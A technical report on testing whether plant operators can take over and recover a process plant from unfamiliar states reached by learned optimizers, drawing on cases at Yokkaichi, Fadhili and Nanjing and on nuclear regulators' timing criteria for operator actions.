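# Testing whether operators can recover a plant from states chosen by a learned optimizer

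## Learned optimizers, training simulators and the question of human recovery

A process plant makes its product in a continuous flow, for example by refining crude oil into petrol or cleaning raw gas. Process control keeps the plant's temperatures, pressures, levels and flows where they should be. Automatic controllers make constant small corrections. Operators in a control room watch the screens, change the controllers' targets when conditions change, and step in by hand when the automation can't correct a problem.

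In the past few years, some plants have added a learned optimizer, which is software that chooses targets or valve positions to meet an objective such as lower energy use. It follows a policy fitted to data or learned in simulation, and it may hold a plant at operating points that its operators have never run by hand. If the optimizer stops or begins to malfunction, the operators must take over a plant in a condition they may not know. Many large plants already own an operator training simulator, roughly the control-room equivalent of a flight simulator, which can be used to test whether operators could bring the plant to safety from such a condition.

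### The layers of plant control

The backbone of a modern plant is its distributed control system, a network of controllers and operator screens that connects to the plant's sensors and valves. Its simplest element is the single loop. A sensor measures one quantity, say the liquid level at the foot of a column. A controller compares the reading with a setpoint, the value the level ought to have, and moves one valve to close the gap. The usual rule for how far to move it is PID control, for proportional, integral and derivative:

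$$u(t) = K_p\,e(t) + K_i\int_0^t e(\tau)\,d\tau + K_d\,\frac{de(t)}{dt}$$

Here $e$ is the gap between setpoint and reading, $u$ is the signal to the valve, and the three $K$s are constants that an engineer tunes. The integral term adds up past error, so a controller carries some history with it. (This is one reason why an "optimizer-chosen state", the full condition of the plant at a moment when the optimizer has been steering it, has to take in the controllers as well as the temperatures, levels, flows and inventories.)

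PID loops struggle when several things disturb the plant at once or when the targets keep changing, as the control-system maker Yokogawa (2022) explained in a release about its own alternative. Many plants therefore put advanced process control on top of the loops, most often model predictive control. At regular intervals, this software uses a mathematical model of the process to predict the effect of possible moves. It picks the sequence of moves that best meets the targets within the limits, passes the first step to the PID loops as new setpoints, and starts over with fresh readings. Because the software holds the plant steadier, the plant can run closer to its limits, where output or efficiency is best but there is less margin when something fails.

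A learned optimizer can sit above these layers or replace some of them, and this choice heavily affects how much a crew has to do at takeover (the passage of control from the optimizer to the operators). Some products only suggest setpoints, so the operator never gives up control. Others enter the setpoints themselves. If one of these stops, the PID loops underneath normally keep holding the last setpoints it sent, so the plant is still under automatic control when the crew takes over, though perhaps at odd setpoints. The most ambitious products set the valves directly. If one of these stops and engineers have not prepared a fallback loop, no loop underneath is regulating the plant. The valves stay where they are or go to a preset position, and someone has to start moving them.

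Two further layers exist for when control fails. Alarms call the operator's attention to a reading that has left its normal band. Interlocks shut down equipment when a limit is reached, independently of optimizer and operators. (Engineers also use the word for logic that blocks a start-up until certain conditions hold, which is the sense that Yokogawa's release gives it.)

Even on automated units, according to Yokogawa, experienced operators have to halt the automation and change its settings when, for example, rain suddenly cools the equipment. Taking over is therefore not new to operators, but in the past they or a controller with targets they had set had usually brought the plant to the state it was in when they took over.

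### A distillation column at Yokkaichi

The best-documented learned optimizer in a chemical plant runs a butadiene purification column at the Yokkaichi works of ENEOS Materials, a Japanese maker of synthetic rubber. Nearly everything public about it comes from ENEOS Materials and Yokogawa, which supplied the software, so the figures are the companies' own. The most useful account for this report is a Yokogawa-sponsored article in Control Global, *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*.

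A distillation column separates liquids by boiling point. Butadiene boils at nearly the same temperature as the hydrocarbons that come with it, so good separation needs steady conditions. The operators wanted a steady liquid level and a pure product, while heating the column with as much waste heat and as little steam as possible. These aims conflict, and changes in the weather make them all harder to meet. Neither PID loops nor advanced process control had managed to balance them. Yoshiro Sakura of ENEOS Materials told a Yokogawa users' conference that operators did this by hand, adjusting two valves about every 15 minutes.

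The replacement is a reinforcement learning algorithm called FKDPP (Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming), which Yokogawa developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and gradually learns a policy (a rule that maps each situation to an action) that earns a high reward. Engineers define a good result through the reward function, and the program works out the valve moves. In remarks that Yokogawa (2023) published, Takamitsu Matsubara of the Nara institute said that designing this function is the key to the method.

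The team built a dynamic simulator and trained the policy there to avoid this trial and error on a working column. Yokogawa's 2022 release describes a plant model based on design information, while Control Global describes one based on actual plant data. Both could be true, since engineers commonly build such a model from the design and then adjust it to the data. Engineers then checked the policy against past operating records and live readings, and asked veteran operators whether its instructions satisfied them. The team trained the policy further where its behaviour was hard to explain or the energy benefit was unclear.

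For the next six months, the software only recommended valve settings, which operators reviewed and entered if they accepted them. The team then let the software move the valves itself, within rule-based limits and with the existing alarms and interlocks still active. It ran the column for 35 days (840 hours), from January 17 to February 21, 2022, with no manual takeover and no product outside specification. At the previous rate of one adjustment every 15 minutes, operators would have made about 3,360 adjustments in that time.

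The test resumed after a maintenance shutdown, and ENEOS Materials formally adopted the software in March 2023. According to Sakura, the software has been in service for more than four years, through further shutdowns, without problems from the model. Steam use fell by about 40% compared with the amount operators had used to maintain the liquid level manually.

That steam figure is also the best public hint that the column now runs in a new state. A column that keeps its level on so much less steam has a different heat balance from the one its operators used to run, and they would inherit that heat balance at a takeover. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, an interview with the plant's production team, staff say that the software sometimes makes valve moves "that humans would never think of", and that a human can't work the two valves at the same time. Strange moves don't necessarily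 produce strange states, though, and the level stays within about 5% of its target.

The same interview contains the nearest thing to evidence about takeover. During the 35 days, operators telephoned a member of the team several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was doing things with the valves that they had not thought of. There was no manual takeover in that period, so the AI evidently stayed on, and since nothing went wrong, that was presumably the right decision. But the operators, who knew the column well, could not tell from the screens whether the AI's actions were clever or faulty.

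### From one column to a catalogue item

For some years Yokkaichi was nearly the only example of its kind. In October 2025 Yokogawa and the Saudi oil company Aramco announced that several coordinated FKDPP agents were controlling acid gas removal at the Fadhili gas plant, where an amine solvent strips hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide out of raw gas. Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025), which carries the company text, reports that the agents were trained on a simulator and then introduced in three phases. The initial results were 10–15% less amine and steam, about 5% less power, and "a significant decrease in operator manual intervention". A detailed evaluation was still under way.

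Thirteen months later the technique became a product feature. Yokogawa began selling CENTUM R7.02, a new version of its distributed control system with AI functions as standard, on November 19, 2026, according to its launch announcement, *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026). *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), published by Le Fil IA, identifies the control function as reinforcement learning. That detail deserves some caution because Le Fil IA is a French news site where AI agents write the articles and no human reads them before publication. By its account, the learned policy runs as a block inside the same controller that runs the ordinary loops, and the operator follows it from the usual console as if it were a PID loop. Yokogawa has installed more than 30,000 CENTUM systems since 1975. Few of them will run a learned optimizer soon,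 but a plant that wants one may no longer need a separate integration project.

The American firm Honeywell is taking a similar approach to Yokogawa's. In June 2026 it introduced a platform whose AI agents deal with abnormal situations on the operator's behalf, with a proof of concept at the petrochemical producer Borouge's site in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026) gives selling points that include letting each operator take on more responsibility and helping less experienced operators run plants as a veteran would. If the platform works as advertised, it probably also removes the small upsets from which operators learn to handle large ones.

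### What a training simulator is

An operator training simulator joins a dynamic model of a plant to a copy of its control screens, so that operators can practise in real time. *Exploiting Operator Training Systems in chemical plants* (Cuypers, Boelen and Logist, 2025) describes the simulators that the chemical company BASF uses at its Antwerp site. The process model calculates how material and energy move through the equipment, so closing a valve in the model can raise the pressure elsewhere after a realistic delay. A second component reproduces the plant's control logic and interlocks. The trainee's console has the same screens as the control room, and at BASF the same four-monitor layout. A trainer at a separate instructor station starts scenarios and introduces disturbances such as equipment failures.

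These simulators also store initial conditions, which are snapshots of the entire simulated plant, for instance at full load or cold before a start-up. Loading one puts the trainee at that point within moments. A recovery test relies on this feature more than any other. An engineer can let the optimizer control the simulated plant, save a snapshot of any state it reaches, and have a crew start from there.

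Simulators vary in quality. BASF's high-fidelity systems use control components virtually identical to the plant's and an exact replica of its safety logic, and they can simulate a full start-up and shutdown. BASF generally considers them for plants with more than 5,000 input and output points. Its cheaper mid-fidelity systems, meant for plants with 1,000 to 2,000 points, simplify the physics, imitate the screens, and typically can't simulate a start-up. A recovery test seems to need a high-fidelity simulator, because a crew in trouble may shut the unit down and the interlocks have to act when the real ones would. The simulator also has to match the plant as it changes. BASF updates its simulators once or twice a year, because training on an outdated one loses much of its value.

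Simulators are normally used for training. New operators learn to read the process, then to run it through load changes and small disturbances, and eventually to handle major failures and complete start-ups and shutdowns. For practice without an instructor, BASF sometimes sets numerical criteria, such as reaching a goal within a time limit without exceeding certain process values. These criteria are already close in form to a criterion for recovery, which would require operators to bring the plant from the takeover state to a defined safe end state without crossing a defined limit.

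BASF has also used a simulator to test a way of stabilizing a plant after a serious disturbance. For the steam cracker, the biggest and most complex plant on its Antwerp site, engineers developed a "parking lot" sequence that moves about 150 setpoints, valves and other variables to preset positions, which keeps the plant stable and avoids a full trip. They verified the sequence on a high-fidelity simulator and trained operators there on what to expect before installing it. Cuypers and colleagues report that it has since run a couple of times in the real plant and worked as expected. Testing recovery from a learned optimizer would work in much the same way, but the optimizer would supply the starting states and a crew would do much of what the sequence does.

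The ENEOS optimizer learned its policy on OmegaLand, a simulation environment from a Yokogawa subsidiary. Automation World's *Omega Simulation Releases Enhanced Version of OmegaLand Integrated Dynamic Simulation Environment* (2017) describes OmegaLand as a core element of that subsidiary's plant training simulator. This shared software makes it easier to put an optimizer and a crew on the same model. But an error in the model that skewed the optimizer's training would skew the test in the same direction, and a model that engineers have checked against ordinary operation may be least accurate at unusual operating points.

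### What a long run leaves open

The 840 hours at Yokkaichi are good evidence that the controller works, but they don't show whether people could recover the column if the controller stopped. Nobody took over from it during those hours, so there was no recovery to observe, and public accounts describe none in the years since.

The plant's staff answer this worry by saying they can "simply stop the AI and go back to normal DCS operation" (DCS being the distributed control system). That was a fair answer in 2022, when the operators had worked the two valves by hand for years and had just spent six months typing in the software's settings. Yokogawa's 2022 release also mentions planned responses to a malfunction of the AI. But before the optimizer, normal operation meant a person adjusting these valves every 15 minutes. Nobody has done that routinely for four years, so the skill has presumably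 faded in some operators, and anyone hired since may never have had it. When ENEOS Materials adopted the software, the company's Masataka Masutani named the retirement of experienced personnel as one of the industry's problems. At Fadhili, where several agents coordinate, a crew might have to take over more than two valves at once.

Whether operators can recover the plant still matters when it has interlocks. ENEOS Materials designed its system on the principle that the AI is never the only safety barrier, which removes much of the danger but not all of it. An interlock acts only at the limits its designers foresaw, and after a trip the crew must still make safe a unit full of hot or pressurised material. Trips are also expensive, which is why BASF built a sequence to avoid them.

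What a crew would face depends on why control came back to them, and two cases need separate treatment from here on.

In a dropout, the optimizer stops, for example because a server fails or the network link goes down, while the plant is in a state it had chosen correctly. The instruments still read correctly, and in a well-designed system an alarm announces the loss. The crew's difficulty is the state itself, which may be unfamiliar, may be close to a limit, and may have been stable only because something was constantly correcting it.

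In wrong steering, the optimizer is still running and is moving the plant toward a bad state. For example, a level sensor on a column might stick at a reading slightly above target. The optimizer keeps drawing off liquid to bring the reading down, so the true level falls while the screen looks almost normal. No alarm marks the start of this. Before the crew can begin to recover, they have to notice that something is off, decide that the software is wrong (the judgement that Yokkaichi's operators were telephoning about) and disconnect it, and the plant's state gets worse in the meantime. Switching to manual doesn't solve the problem here, because the operators then have the same false reading.

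A crew could be good at recovering from an optimizer dropout and poor at recovering from wrong steering, or the reverse, so the two need different tests. To test a dropout, the tester can load a snapshot and switch the optimizer off. To test wrong steering, the tester has to keep the optimizer connected and have it make realistic errors while the crew watches.

No published test appears to have started operators on a high-fidelity simulator from states chosen by a learned optimizer and measured how often they brought the plant to a safe state. The companies' accounts of Yokkaichi and Fadhili don't report one. The nearest evidence comes from older forms of automation, including an accident and a takeover drill at an air separation plant, and from the nuclear and aviation industries, which have long tested crews on simulators.

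## An accident and a takeover drill at an air separation plant

The nearest published precedent comes from an air separation plant in Nanjing that supplies oxygen to a steelworks. Its control algorithm once wrongly steered the plant into a serious upset, and the operators who took over were slow to recover it. Yang, Shao and colleagues (2023) reported the accident in *Shadow operator* and built a simulator drill in response, in which an algorithm makes deliberate mistakes and a trainee has to catch them.

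In the simulator study *Managing the unexpected* (2025), operators control the plant manually after a pressure loop, a temperature loop or a nitrogen supply fails. In *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024), reinforcement learning recommends a value, and the operator of a simulated formaldehyde plant enters it. Neither study requires operators to take over from a controller that is running the plant badly.

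### How nitrogen blocks an argon column

An air separation plant cools air to between about −170°C and −190°C and distils it into oxygen, nitrogen and argon. Argon's boiling point is between those of oxygen and nitrogen, so it collects partway down the main low-pressure column. A side stream from that point feeds a separate argon column. This feed is roughly 10% argon and 90% oxygen, and normally contains at most a few hundred parts per million of nitrogen.

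That trace of nitrogen can stop the argon column from working. Nitrogen has the lowest boiling point of the three gases, so it rises with the argon and gathers at the top, where a condenser turns vapour back into the liquid that runs down over the trays. If too much gathers there, the condenser liquefies less vapour, and less vapour flows up the column. Eventually the flow is too weak to hold the liquid on the trays, and the liquid drains to the bottom. Engineers call this dumping, and it is the usual mechanism behind what Yang and colleagues call nitrogen blockage. In a patent application from the gas company BOC, *Process and apparatus for controlling argon column feedstreams*, Al-Chalabi (1989) put recovery from a serious dump at about a day.

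Al-Chalabi also explained that operators ran the plant well away from the dumping condition, giving up some argon, so that they could notice a dump approaching and correct it in time. An optimizer with argon yield in its objective can score higher by using up that margin, which operators need when they have to step in.

The danger is greatest when the plant changes its output. Plants commonly control the argon content of the feed as a stand-in for its nitrogen content. In *Development of a Monitor for Nitrogen in Feedstream to Crude Argon Column*, Baba, Seki and Yuzawa (2007) simulated an increase from 70% to 100% of capacity. Holding the argon content at its usual value let nitrogen climb to about 10% of the gas at the top of the argon column, which is sometimes enough to cause a dump. A lower argon target removed the danger, but the column then yielded about 5% less crude argon at full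 load and about 10% less at 70%.

### Six hours at Nanjing

The Nanjing plant has a nominal capacity of 20,000 cubic metres of oxygen gas an hour, and it moves between four working points, from 18,000 to 21,000, as the steelworks' demand changes. It has to complete a step from 19,000 to 20,000 within 20 minutes. An operator doing this by hand typically makes 80 to 100 adjustments in that time. A predictive controller had therefore taken over load changes, and the operators supervised it.

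The controller gave a high weight to the argon content of the feed to the argon column. Another reading, the argon content at the top of the second argon column, serves as the blockage indicator. An alarm sounds if this indicator falls below 97%, and the operators must stop production immediately if it falls below 92%.

During an automatic load change, the feed reading was 2.5641% below the true value. To four decimals that is 1/39, so it is probably a relative error, which on a feed with 10% argon would be about a quarter of a percentage point. The controller responded to the false reading, and Yang and colleagues conclude that this led directly to the accident. They don't explain the steps in between, but presumably the controller acted to raise an argon content that was already high enough. As Al-Chalabi described, the moves that bring more argon into the feed, such as drawing off more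 oxygen, also bring in more nitrogen.

The operators did not understand the controller's odd early moves and left it running. They switched it off only when the indicator fell below 97% and set off the alarm. Their manual operation was then slow and inefficient, and the indicator kept falling, to below 92%. They took a long time to stabilize the plant and then gave control back to the algorithm. The event lasted six hours. The plant discharged a large amount of argon, and its oxygen was so far out of specification that steel production suffered.

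The crew may also have been working with the false reading for part of that time. Yang and colleagues mark the moment the operators switched off the controller as A, an instrument engineer's calibration of the feed reading as B, and the return to stable conditions as C. If the letters follow the clock, the calibration exposed the error only after the takeover. (The wording also allows that the calibration introduced the error in the first place.)

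It's hard to know how much of the fall from 97% to 92% was the crew's fault. Yang and colleagues blame the crew's sluggish operation, but the process responds slowly, and some of the fall at Nanjing may have been unavoidable by the time the alarm sounded. In a later demonstration on the simulator, the argon reading kept rising for a while even after a competent controller had taken over from a struggling novice. An engineer could help settle this by loading the state at the alarm into a simulator and seeing how well an expert, or the algorithm with correct readings, does from there. Any recovery test would benefit from the same check, because engineers can learn little about a crew from a state that nobody can recover from.

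### The troublemaker

Yang and colleagues built the shadow operator, a predictive controller with five training roles. The first four teach manual skill. The trainee watches it carry out a load change, shares the ten valves and setpoints with it, asks it for advice, and can hand the plant over to it when things go wrong. In the fifth role, the troublemaker, it runs the plant, sometimes badly.

The controller acts every 30 seconds, in two layers. The upper layer picks a steady state to aim for, with the lowest electricity use that still meets the limits on safety and purity. It relies on a table of gains, $K$, which gives the eventual effect of each setting on each flow and purity:

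$$Y = K(w)\,U + D$$

Here $U$ is the list of settings, $Y$ the resulting flows and purities, $w$ the oxygen load, and $D$ a correction term. The lower layer plans the moves that will bring the plant to that state, with a cap on how far each setting may move in one step. The troublemaker produces its faults by corrupting one piece of this calculation at a time, or several together:

- Replacing $K$ with a wrong table gives wrong steady-state targets. This can happen in a real plant when engineers don't maintain the model over a long period. The controller then aims for a state in which the flows of material don't balance.
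- Changing the caps on the moves makes them uncoordinated, so that some valves run ahead of others. The real counterpart is a controller whose designers misjudged how a valve behaves, for instance after maintenance.
- Replacing a true reading with a false one recreates the cause of the Nanjing accident.

One published example combines wrong targets with uncoordinated moves. The oxygen flow rises from 18,000 to 19,000 as it should, but the air feed and nitrogen product aren't adjusted to match, and the argon reading swings widely. A trainee who watched only the oxygen flow would have seen nothing wrong.

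The program chooses at random among nine abnormal modes and one normal mode. On screen, the trainee can either keep trusting the algorithm (the default) or take away its authority. The aim is to take over before the plant's safety alarm goes off and then bring the plant to a safe state as soon as possible, which the crew at Nanjing failed to do.

Including a normal mode was a good decision, because otherwise a trainee could do well by always taking over at once. Even so, the drill calls for takeover far more often than real work does. If the ten modes are equally likely, immediate takeover is right nine times out of ten, whereas the optimizer on the Yokkaichi column ran for 35 days without needing a takeover. The drill may also make false readings too easy to catch. In the equations, the fault alters only the value that the controller uses. If the trainee's screen still shows the true value,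 the trainee has a clue that the Nanjing crew apparently lacked.

### Two trainees and three faults

Yang and colleagues tried the system on two novices of similar skill, picked from a group of five. They randomly assigned one to learn from the shadow operator and the other to learn from the plant's chief operator. Neither novice had ever carried out a load change on the real plant.

The first experiment measured manual skill over 27 examinations and did not use the troublemaker. The trainee taught by the algorithm scored lower than the other trainee in the first eight examinations, then overtook them. In the last six, the trainee taught by the algorithm averaged 91.7 points out of 100, while the other averaged 85.3.

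In the second experiment, both trainees supervised the algorithm through three load changes, two from 18,000 to 19,000 and one from 18,000 to 20,000. The algorithm made a different programmed mistake in each. The trainee who had learned from the algorithm took over earlier and scored higher. But even the fastest takeover came 114 seconds after the wrong decision, and the algorithm would have acted at least three more times by then. Yang and colleagues attribute the delay to the plant's slow response, since the effects of a bad move take a while to show.

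The 114 seconds is probably the most useful number in the study, though it's only a rough guide. An unwarned crew would probably take longer. Yang and colleagues don't report what the trainees were told, but their screen had an option for dismissing the algorithm, which is a strong hint that it may misbehave, and people find a fault faster when they expect one. The trainees were novices, though, and a veteran might recognise a strange move before its effects appear. The lag also depends on the process and the fault, so it can't be applied to a plant that responds faster.

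The comparison between the trainees supports much less. Only one person was trained with each method, so any difference could come from the people rather than the training, and more runs with the same pair wouldn't fix that. Yang and colleagues plan to recruit more participants. Still, the result fits the plausible idea that people who have watched an algorithm work correctly many times notice sooner when it doesn't.

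Even with more people, it would be hard to judge recovery from the scores. The trainee who took over later started with the plant in worse condition and was also the weaker manual operator, so the lower score combines the effects of slow detection, a harder starting state and less skill. To separate these, a tester could time the takeover in one set of runs and, in another, start everyone from the same saved state with the algorithm already off.

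The score combines plant safety, product purity, completion time and energy use. It doesn't measure recoverability, the probability that a crew reaches a safe end state without crossing a limit, because a fast run that uses little energy might offset a lapse in safety. The scoring may also be biased towards trainees who learned from a predictive controller, since Yang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic load change operation education in air separation processes*, based the method on data from such a controller's operation.

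The core of the simulator is a set of models fitted to the plant's behaviour at typical working points and blended in between. The shadow operator's controller predicts the plant the same way. This method reproduces ordinary load changes reasonably well, but it probably can't reproduce dumping, which is an abrupt collapse. If it can't, the drill leaves out the worst part of the accident it was built to prevent.

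### From injected faults to optimizer-chosen states

Still, a recovery test could reuse much of the drill. The algorithm is in charge when the run begins and trusting it is the default, as in a real control room. At least one of the faults has caused a real accident. The drill records the time of the wrong decision and the time of the takeover separately, so a tester can see how long detection took. The faults are also easy to create, since each requires changing only a few numbers in an existing controller.

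Every run of the drill begins at an operating point that the plant uses routinely, and the trouble comes from an injected fault. The trainees never had to take over from a state that the algorithm had reached by working correctly and that no operator would have chosen. A recovery test would inject the fault only after the plant had settled in a state chosen by the optimizer.

The controller is also only a borderline case of a learned optimizer. Engineers fitted its model to data, but the model blends four linear ones, and an engineer can look up what it predicts for each valve. A policy trained by reinforcement learning may have no table of gains to corrupt. A tester could still feed it false readings in the same way, since any controller needs inputs. For the other two faults, the tester could alter the simulated plant without changing the policy, for example by giving a valve a different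 response.

Air separation has moved closer to learned control since the Nanjing study. *Data-Driven Nonlinear Model Predictive Control for Air Separation Units* (Krespach, Blum and colleagues, 2026) reports that the industrial gas company Linde now runs several production plants with a predictive controller whose model is a neural network trained on past plant data. At one plant, oxygen impurity in the nitrogen product averaged 0.023 parts per million over 13 days, compared with 0.059 over 20 days under the previous controls. Krespach and colleagues say this steadiness would let the plant run closer to its product limits, although they haven't done this yet.

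That plant switches automatically to its basic controllers if the network's predictions get worse, if purity slips or if the computer system has a problem. This should make a dropout much milder than a sudden return to manual control. It may help less when a reading drifts slowly, because the basic controllers could be relying on the same instrument. Operators still get some practice when the plant changes between making gas and making liquid. They take the neural-network controller offline and make the change by hand, because it can't turn machines on and off. Krespach and colleagues suggest automating that step too.

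## Defining recovery: the safe end state and the time available

Two testers could study the Nanjing accident and disagree about whether the crew recovered the plant, because the operators stabilized it only after it had passed the point at which they had to stop production. A recovery test therefore needs a pass criterion that the testers write down before the first run. If they write it afterwards, they will be tempted to fit it to the crews' results.

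### Where the crew has to end up

The most demanding end state is a return to a familiar operating point, such as the settings operators used before the plant had an optimizer. Operators can keep the plant running and making product there indefinitely. But getting there can take hours in a slow process, and most of that time tests ordinary operating skill. A crew could make the plant safe in 15 minutes and then fail the test by making a mistake in a routine load change.

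A stable hold is a less demanding end state. The crew keeps the plant roughly where it is, much as BASF's "parking lot" sequence does for a steam cracker. This is quick, and it's probably closest to what matters in the first minutes after a takeover. But a plant can look stable for a while when it isn't. A level might stay steady only because surplus liquid is filling a tank downstream. So the criterion has to specify which variables must hold steady and for how long, and that time should be longer than the slowest of them takes to respond.

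Controlled shutdown is the easiest end state to define, and operators already have procedures for it. For plant fires, nuclear regulators require the crew to reach and maintain hot shutdown, in which the reactor is off but still hot. Each plant's technical specifications define the exact conditions. However, shutting down a process plant is expensive and stresses the equipment. If crews can always pass by shutting down at once, the tester learns little except that the shutdown procedure works.

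A sensible default is to count either a stable hold or a controlled shutdown as recovery, and to record which one the crew chose. The tester can separately time the return to a familiar operating point.

### Limits and automatic trips

The limits that a crew may not cross should be the values at which interlocks act, plus any damage limit that no interlock guards. Alarm limits are usually too strict, because an alarm is often what prompts the crew to act, and an optimizer that runs close to its constraints might set one off in normal operation. Product specifications are also unsuitable, because a crew should be free to spoil some product to keep the plant safe. The limits should include both upper and lower bounds, since a crew that drains a column too fast can run its pump dry.

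The tester should compare these limits with the true values in the simulator's model, since the screen may be showing a false reading.

It's less obvious whether an interlock trip should count as a failure. The interlock has worked as designed, and the plant may be safe. *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (1994), an American Nuclear Society standard, treats an automatic reactor trip as the start of the operators' work. But a recovery test is meant to find out whether operators can bring the plant back without relying on the last automatic barrier, and a crew that lets the unit trip hasn't done that.

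A reasonable rule is to count an automatic trip as a failure and a shutdown that the crew starts before reaching the limit as a pass. If early shutdowns also counted as failures, crews would have a reason to delay shutting down for too long. The run should continue after a trip, because the crew still has to make the unit safe, and the tester can score that part separately. A crew that bypasses an interlock to avoid a trip should fail the run, whatever happens next.

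### What the optimizer leaves behind

When the optimizer drops out, the crew takes over from whatever fallback the engineers chose. Freezing the valves prevents unexpected movements, which makes it easier for the crew to see what the plant itself is doing, but a state that needed constant correction starts to drift immediately.

If the optimizer's last setpoints stay in force, the ordinary control loops give the crew some time. But those setpoints may only work together, so an operator who changes one back to a familiar value could upset the others.

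A fallback controller, like the basic controllers that take over at Linde's plant, can handle most of the early recovery for the crew, but it has to suit the state in which it takes over. If a level is at 78% and the fallback controller still has its old setpoint of 60%, it will open the drain valve hard and cause a second upset that the crew must deal with.

The run should reproduce whichever arrangement the real plant has. If the engineers haven't chosen one yet, they can compare the options with little effort by running the same starting state with each.

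The criterion also has to specify what help the crew may use. Guidance from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, NRC (2016), sensibly lets analysts count only on alarms, controls, displays and equipment that would still work during the event. If a server failure stops the optimizer, any screen that explains its moves probably goes down too, so the crew in the test shouldn't have it. The NRC also assumes the smallest operating staff that the plant's technical specifications allow. At Yokkaichi, operators telephoned a colleague when the AI puzzled them. A tester could allow such a call, but the colleague should take as long to respond as they would in the middle of the night.

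The criterion should explicitly forbid the crew from switching the optimizer back on until they have reached the end state. A restart might be the quickest way to recover from a real dropout, but a test that allowed one would not show whether the crew could cope alone.

### Time available and time required

Time available runs from the initiating event until the plant crosses a limit if nobody acts. If several variables are moving toward their limits, the one that will arrive first sets the time. For variables $x_i$ that move at steady rates $r_i$ toward limits $L_i$,

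$$T_{\text{available}} = \min_i \frac{|L_i - x_i|}{r_i}$$

Plant variables rarely change at a steady rate, so a tester can get a better estimate of the time available by loading the starting state, triggering the event and letting the simulator run with nobody at the console.

Time required is the sum of four parts:

$$T_{\text{required}} = T_{\text{detect}} + T_{\text{diagnose}} + T_{\text{act}} + T_{\text{respond}}$$

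The crew notices that something is wrong, works out what it is, makes the necessary moves, and waits for the plant to respond. Recovery requires $T_{\text{required}} < T_{\text{available}}$, and the margin is the difference:

$$M = T_{\text{available}} - T_{\text{required}}$$

A hypothetical distillation column has an interlock that trips the unit when the liquid level at the bottom of the column reaches 90%. When the optimizer drops out, the valves stay in position with slightly more liquid arriving at the bottom than leaving, and the level rises by 1.5 percentage points a minute. The crew needs 4 minutes to detect the rise, 6 to diagnose it and 3 to act, and the level takes another 3 minutes to stop rising, for a total of 16 minutes.

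From a level of 60%, the column has 30 points to go, which gives the crew 20 minutes and a margin of 4. Now suppose that the optimizer prefers a level of 78%, because the column recovers more heat there. Time available falls to 8 minutes, and the crew fails. The trip comes 4 minutes into the diagnosis, before anyone has touched a valve. The starting level at which the margin is exactly zero is

$$90 - 1.5 \times 16 = 66\%$$

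Each minute the crew saves raises this ceiling by 1.5 points. An alarm that cut detection from 4 minutes to 1 would raise it to 70.5%, still well below the level the optimizer tends to choose.

A full criterion for the 60% case might require the crew, with minimum staffing and the optimizer off, either to hold the true level between 30% and 80% for half an hour or to complete the shutdown procedure. It would also require that the level never reach 90% or fall below 10%.

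The formulas are more useful for planning a run than for judging it. Time available assumes that nobody acts, but a good crew may gain time by cutting the feed as soon as it sees the level rising and looking for the cause afterwards, and a crew that makes a wrong move loses time. The tester should therefore judge the run by whether the level reached 90% in the simulator, and use the four times to explain the result. If a crew trips the column after 8 minutes, the tester can't tell how long it would have needed and has to measure that from an easier starting state.

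### Why a slow plant is harder to read

A slow plant is generally easier to rescue. Slowness mainly helps with diagnosis and action, which take people about the same time whatever the plant is doing. It helps much less with detection.

In the column, the level rises 6 points during the 4 minutes of detection. Suppose the crew notices the rise only because the level has moved that far. If the column were four times slower, the level would take 16 minutes to rise those 6 points. The plant's response would presumably take longer as well, so the level would still rise another 4.5 points after the crew had acted. Only the rise during the 9 minutes of diagnosis and action would be smaller, about 3.4 points instead of 13.5. The highest starting level would go up from 66% to about 76%. Even an extremely slow column couldn't start above 79.5%, because the level would still rise 10.5 points during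 detection and response.

The real situation may be worse. Operators can mistake a very slow drift for normal variation, or another job may distract them. Yang and colleagues attributed the 114-second delay in their drill to the same slowness. The plant also responds slowly after the crew acts, so an operator who sees no effect may repeat the correction and overshoot. An alarm for the dropout itself is especially valuable on a slow plant, because the crew no longer has to wait for the level to move.

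### How nuclear regulators compare the two times

In 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant damaged cables to both the main and backup equipment for safe shutdown. The NRC then required plants to separate such equipment with barriers or distance. Some plants relied instead on sending operators out to work valves and breakers by hand. The NRC's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (NUREG-1852, 2007) explains how to judge whether such a plan would work.

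It usefully distinguishes feasible actions from reliable ones. An action is feasible if people can complete it in the time available, and one success in three attempts is enough to show this. It is reliable if different crews can do it repeatedly, under somewhat varying conditions, with a high success rate. To show feasibility, plant staff calculate the time available and then time one randomly selected crew carrying out the actions. They must not limit the selection to recently trained crews or lay out the tools beforehand.

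For reliability, the NRC looks for more time than the demonstration took. The extra time covers differences between crews and whatever the drill leaves out, such as smoke or a locked door. The NRC searched for data on how much extra time is enough, found none suitable, and turned to a panel of six experts in 2004. The exercise suggested a factor of two, so if the demonstration takes 15 minutes, at least 30 should be available. The NRC reports this figure as an illustration and doesn't require it.

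The NRC's 2016 guidance covers manual actions more generally, and it accepts a margin equal to the longest time operators would need to recover from any single credible error. It calls for closer review where the margin is small, for example under 30 minutes. At an existing plant, every crew must then perform the actions on a simulator of that plant, and each crew's time plus the margin must be less than the time available. These simulator runs are part of integrated system validation, the industry's test of crew, procedures and control room together. If the crews can't meet the time limit, the plant should consider automating the action.

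Either approach would be much stricter on the column than simply comparing the times. Doubling the 16 minutes to 32 lowers the highest acceptable starting level to 42%. If undoing one wrong valve move takes 6 minutes (3 to act and 3 for the plant to respond), a one-error margin puts the limit at 57%. The crew that started from 60% with 4 minutes to spare would fail either test. The factor of two is probably too strict for work done entirely from a console, since the experts were thinking of people moving around a burning plant. The one-error margin seems a better fit, because operators are quite likely to make a wrong first move when the plant is in an unfamiliar state.

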